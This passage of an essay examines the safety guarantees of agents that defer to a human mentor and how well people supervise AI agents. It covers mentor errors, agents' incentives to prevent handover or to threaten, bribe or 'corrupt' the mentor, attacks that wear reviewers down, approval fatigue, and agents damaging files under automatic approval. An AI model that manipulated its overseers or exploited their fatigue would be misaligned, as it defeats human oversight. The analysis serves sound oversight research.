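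All of the theorems assume that the environment waits until somebody has chosen an action. Plaut and colleagues suggest a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle as a natural mentor, but traffic keeps moving while the driver decides. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16 seconds with a bare approval prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of what the agent had done. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 450 metres in 16 seconds and over a kilometre in 39. A driver can brake much sooner than that, but may need as long to work out what the car was trying to do.

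### When the mentor makes a mistake

A mentor's mistake can cause immediate harm and also teach the agent that the action is acceptable. How much protection remains afterwards depends on the agent.

The pessimistic agent still accounts for any harm that would lower its score, because the true model very probably stays in the credible set. But once a positive reward refutes the rival model, the agent loses its protection against harm that the score leaves out. If the gardener once pours leftover pesticide down the drain and the plants stay healthy, the machine may start doing so every week.

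The Golden Handcuffs agent has some protection against repeats, but the mentors' mistakes use it up because the formula counts every occurrence of the event, whoever caused it. In the earlier example, the guarantee covers the first 37 occurrences, so a gardener who makes the same mistake once a month uses it up in about three years.

Kosoy's agent is the most fragile, because under all its hypotheses the mentor never does lasting harm. Suppose opening the vent on a freezing night kills a bed of plants one time in ten. The gardener opens it by mistake, and nothing dies. The hypothesis that is right about the plants assigned zero probability to her opening the vent, so the machine discards it. The action is safe under all the remaining hypotheses, so the machine may now open the vent without asking.

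Designers could let every hypothesis give the mentor a small chance of error, but then no action would have zero probability of being taken by her, and the agent would never ask. In Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent instead delegates when every action has an expected loss above a threshold. The mentor may make mistakes, but those that cause large losses must be much rarer than those that cause small ones. A single number sets how steeply the probability of a mistake falls as the loss grows.

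A reader objected that such a mentor will sometimes enter a trap. Kosoy agreed but said that the probability goes to zero as the planning horizon t grows, because the theorem requires the mentor to become more careful. In her example, one action leads into a trap, one wastes a step and one earns a reward. Leaving out constants, the mentor must be about 1 + t^(−1/3) times as likely to choose the useful action as the wasteful one, and her probability of entering the trap must be at most about e^(−t^(2/3)). For a horizon of 1,000 steps, the mentor can waste almost half her time, but her chance of choosing the trap must be at most about 4 × 10^−44.

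People take more care when the stakes are higher, but nobody is that reliable. A tired gardener can turn the wrong valve no matter what it controls. Kosoy calls the assumption about the mentor unrealistically strong.

### Incentives around the handover

An agent might do better by its own measure if it avoided handing over control or influenced what the mentor does with that control. The imitator and Plaut and colleagues' agent don't plan for reward, so they have no motive to do either. The pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs seek reward, but both plan as though they would never hand over control, so they gain nothing by preventing a handover.

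For the same reason, they gain nothing by making a handover easy. Suppose the greenhouse machine removes the roof panels to clean them and plans to replace them before dark. This is a good plan if the machine finishes it. But if a random period of mentor control begins in the afternoon, the gardener takes over a greenhouse with half its roof missing, and the machine had no reason to leave her a note explaining what it was doing.

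The agent's influence over the mentor is a separate problem, especially if she also decides the reward. Cohen and Hutter prove a corollary called "Change is useless". With the same probability as in their precedent theorem, the agent sees no possible benefit in causing an event that has never happened, provided the event isn't too hard to recognise. The machine therefore sees no benefit in being the first to threaten or bribe the gardener. But if she has ever exaggerated a harvest report to please the owner, the corollary no longer covers exaggerated reports.

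*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats manipulating or replacing the mentor as "corruption". The agent learns to avoid corruption if some policy can delay it for a long time with little loss, and if the mentor avoids it as strongly as she would if the agent were going to do its worst forever afterwards. Kosoy considers the second condition much too strong in general. It also requires the mentor to avoid being manipulated, which she may not notice.

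Outsiders can have a motive to influence the mentor even when the agent doesn't. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Advising a more capable agent

The performance theorems guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and Cohen and Hutter argue informally that it would often do better. An agent with no pessimism is close to optimal by definition, whereas people are not. If performance doesn't drop suddenly as β rises, they expect more pessimistic agents to still do modestly better than a human mentor. This is plausible for a β of 0.99, but much less so for the 0.99999999 in the earlier example or the values with hundreds of nines that a rich hypothesis class may require.

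Matching an expert is a low standard on any task the agent already does better than the expert. Suppose an agent plans AI experiments so well that it needs only half as much compute as the best human expert to get the same result. If that expert were the mentor, the agent could waste half its compute and still satisfy a guarantee of mentor-level performance.

On such a task, asking the expert which experiment to run next would usually make the result worse. Her answers are more useful when they contain something the agent can't safely find out by itself. A gardener, for example, may know that a certain mould never leaves a building once it gets in, even if the agent is better at everything else. In the Heaven or Hell problem, too, skill can't replace prior knowledge. Kosoy proves that if the mentor is unsure about the world but has well-calibrated beliefs, the agent can approach the best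 performance those beliefs allow.

People also know what they want and what they will permit. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) classifies why Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops work on its own. In 35% of cases it offers the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asks about a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it needs a password or other access. A user doesn't have to program better than Claude Code to answer these questions.

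What the mentor should do is less clear when the agent proposes something that only the agent understands. If she knows a safe alternative, such as stopping the experiment, she can choose it. The harm bound then holds, but the agent's greater ability goes unused when its plan is new. If stopping is also dangerous, she may have no good option.

### How well people supervise agents

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

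| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information helped, but reviewers found it more tiring. The advantage of the last interface over the full log could be due to chance. Even at the lowest error rate, a reviewer would have about a 75% chance of approving at least one of five unsafe requests, if the errors were independent.

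These reviewers made only a dozen decisions, and half the requests were unsafe, which would keep most people alert. Ordinary users see far more requests, nearly all of them harmless. The headline figure in *the human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, is a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. A high rate is reasonable if most requests are harmless, so it doesn't show whether people read the prompts.

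Interviews suggest that many people stop reading the requests they approve. One software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) paid less attention as the requests became familiar, and another often approved them in a rush to finish something. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described approving actions while thinking only about whether the final result worked.

Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

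Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching to some extent. Interrupting works well when someone can undo the damage, but less well for the 0.8% of actions that Anthropic classified as irreversible, which matter most to the theorems.

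No study shows how many queries a person can answer well. Hundreds per session are clearly too many for most people, and the error rate is high even for a dozen careful decisions. At 33 seconds per query, a person working eight hours without a break could answer about 870. By the earlier calculation, the one-thermometer machine makes roughly 34,000 queries in its first million steps. At one step per second, answering them would take at least four people working full days, even if they never got tired.

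Fatigue also changes which settings are safest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget. In its model, asking the reviewer about every action is less safe than asking about fewer, because a dangerous request may arrive after the reviewer has approved hundreds of harmless ones. This result comes from a model rather than experiments with people, but it shows a gap in the harm bounds.

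The chance of a disaster is at most the agent's share plus the mentor's. Suppose the theorem limits the agent's share to 1%, and the mentor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster each time she takes over. After 1,000 queries, the total chance is at most 11%. A higher β or L reduces the agent's share, but it also produces more queries, many of them false alarms about events such as the millionth step. If those false alarms make the mentor careless, making the agent more cautious can increase the chance of a disaster.

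Designers can watch for this by checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving the same share of requests, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The paper also recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. A gardener who has only answered queries for five years may no longer know what to do on a freezing night.
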